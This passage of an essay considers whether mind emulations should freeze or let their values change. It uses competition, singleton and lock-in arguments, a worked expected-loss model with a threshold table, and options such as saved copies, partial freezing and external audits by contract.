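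Suppose 1 per cent of emulations delete their interest in play so that they can work longer, and their numbers then grow 5 per cent faster each week than everyone else's. They would be the majority in less than two years, even if none of the others stopped enjoying play or decided that it was worthless.

*AGI and Lock-in* gives a milder example from human history. Agriculture led larger groups to live close together, which favoured hierarchical political systems, and people's values probably became more accepting of hierarchy as a result. Competition can also favour good values such as honesty and loyalty, but only while they are useful, so a value that survives competition is not necessarily a better one.

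Competition is a problem whether an emulation's values are frozen or left to wander. The assessor could freeze her concern for claimants and still lose her job to emulations with less of it. If she then can't pay for her hardware, her values will survive only in a file that nobody runs. Competition might even favour frozen minds, as Shulman expected, because copies with identical, stable values can trust one another. In that case, the values most likely to last would be those of whoever built the most productive group first.

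Emulations could try to change the conditions of competition, for example by limiting copying or guaranteeing everyone some computing time. But rivals who ignored the limits would gain an advantage, so Bostrom considered a singleton, a single authority with no superior or equal. In *What is a Singleton?*, he suggests that a singleton could change which traits succeed, but warns that if it goes bad, "a whole civilization goes bad". With many separate states, a badly run one may at least lose ground to the others.

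### A simple comparison of costs

A simple model can show what the choice depends on. Suppose an emulation's present values have a 50 per cent chance of being seriously wrong. Letting them change freely has a 40 per cent chance of repairing them if they are wrong, and a probability *c* of corrupting them if they are sound. Ending up with bad values counts as a loss of 100, however it happens, and ending up with good ones counts as no loss.

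If the emulation freezes its values, they stay wrong half the time, so the expected cost is 0.5 × 100, or 50. If it lets them wander, the cost has two parts:

- **Errors that change fails to repair:** 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30
- **Sound values that change corrupts:** 0.5 × *c* × 100 = 50*c*

The loss from wandering is therefore 30 + 50*c*. Freezing is better only if this loss is more than 50, so *c* must be above 0.4. With these numbers, an emulation should accept quite a high risk of corruption, because its present values are as likely to be wrong as right.

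The answer changes a great deal if it starts with better or worse values. The table keeps the 40 per cent chance of repair:

| Chance that present values are seriously wrong | Freezing is better if the chance of corruption is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 4% |
| 30% | about 17% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 70% | about 93% |
| 80% | never |

To estimate these numbers, an emulation would need to know what counts as a serious error, and if it knew that, it would already have much of the test it is looking for. It would have to use its present values to judge how likely those values are to be wrong. The foreman would put the chance close to zero and conclude that he should freeze his contempt for pity. A more humane emulation might worry about its blind spots and leave itself open to change. So the emulations that most need to change may be the most likely to freeze their values.

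The model also treats all bad outcomes as equally harmful and covers only one period of change. Over many periods, the result depends on whether corruption can be undone. Suppose each period brings a 40 per cent chance of repairing an error and a 5 per cent chance of corrupting sound values. If later changes can repair corruption as easily as the original errors, the expected loss falls from 50 and settles at about 11.

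If corruption is permanent, perhaps because it destroys the ability to notice mistakes, the loss falls to about 20 after four periods and then rises towards 100. By the fifteenth period it is above 50, so freezing at the start would have been better. The emulation would do best to let its values change for four periods and then freeze them, but it would have no way of knowing when those periods were up. Judging by this calculation, though, protecting the ability to correct mistakes may matter more than preventing every bad change.

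### Slow, reversible and partial change

An emulation could take a middle course and let its values change slowly, giving itself and others more time to notice mistakes. Limiting the speed of change by calendar time rather than subjective time would let the friends of a fast emulation keep up. But the limit would also delay good changes. If the foreman's pity returned gradually, his workers might find that too slow.

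It could also keep its changes reversible by saving a frozen copy while another copy wandered. In the simple model, suppose *c* is 0.4, so freezing and wandering each give a loss of 50. If someone could always tell which copy had the better values, the loss would fall to 30, because the only remaining failures would be cases in which both copies were bad. A judge who was right 90% of the time when the copies differed would reduce the loss to 34, and one who was right 60% of the time would reduce it to 46. Choosing at random would leave it at 50.

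A saved copy of the emulation can be useful even without a perfect test for telling growth from corruption, as long as whoever chooses between it and the changed copy does better than chance. Neither copy would be impartial, but outside reviewers could choose after auditing both copies' decisions without knowing which copy made them. The rejected copy may not want to stop existing. Letting it continue with less influence would be kinder than deleting it, but more expensive.

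Another option is to freeze an emulation's values only partly. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it might be good for an institution to resist all but a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. An emulation could likewise forbid itself to change its values for money or while exhausted, but allow itself to be persuaded by a good argument. It could put off deciding on permanent limits until it had reflected for longer. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution could increase its stability gradually in this way, without deciding at the start exactly what to preserve.

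Human values may be too interconnected to freeze a few and leave the others free to change. Even a frozen rule against editing while exhausted depends on what the emulation counts as exhaustion, which could drift. The emulation might do better to put some of the limits outside its own mind. Hanson thought contracts could provide much of the cooperation that others hoped to get from shared values, and contracts could provide some of the protection here too.

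The assessor could sign a contract requiring her to submit two hundred decisions a year to auditors she doesn't choose, and to reopen any file they think she judged unfairly. Her values could then change as she learned, and nobody would have to find and lock the part of her brain that makes her care about claimants. The auditors might have faults too, so she would need a way to challenge them. But if she became callous without noticing, the widow could still have her claim reviewed.
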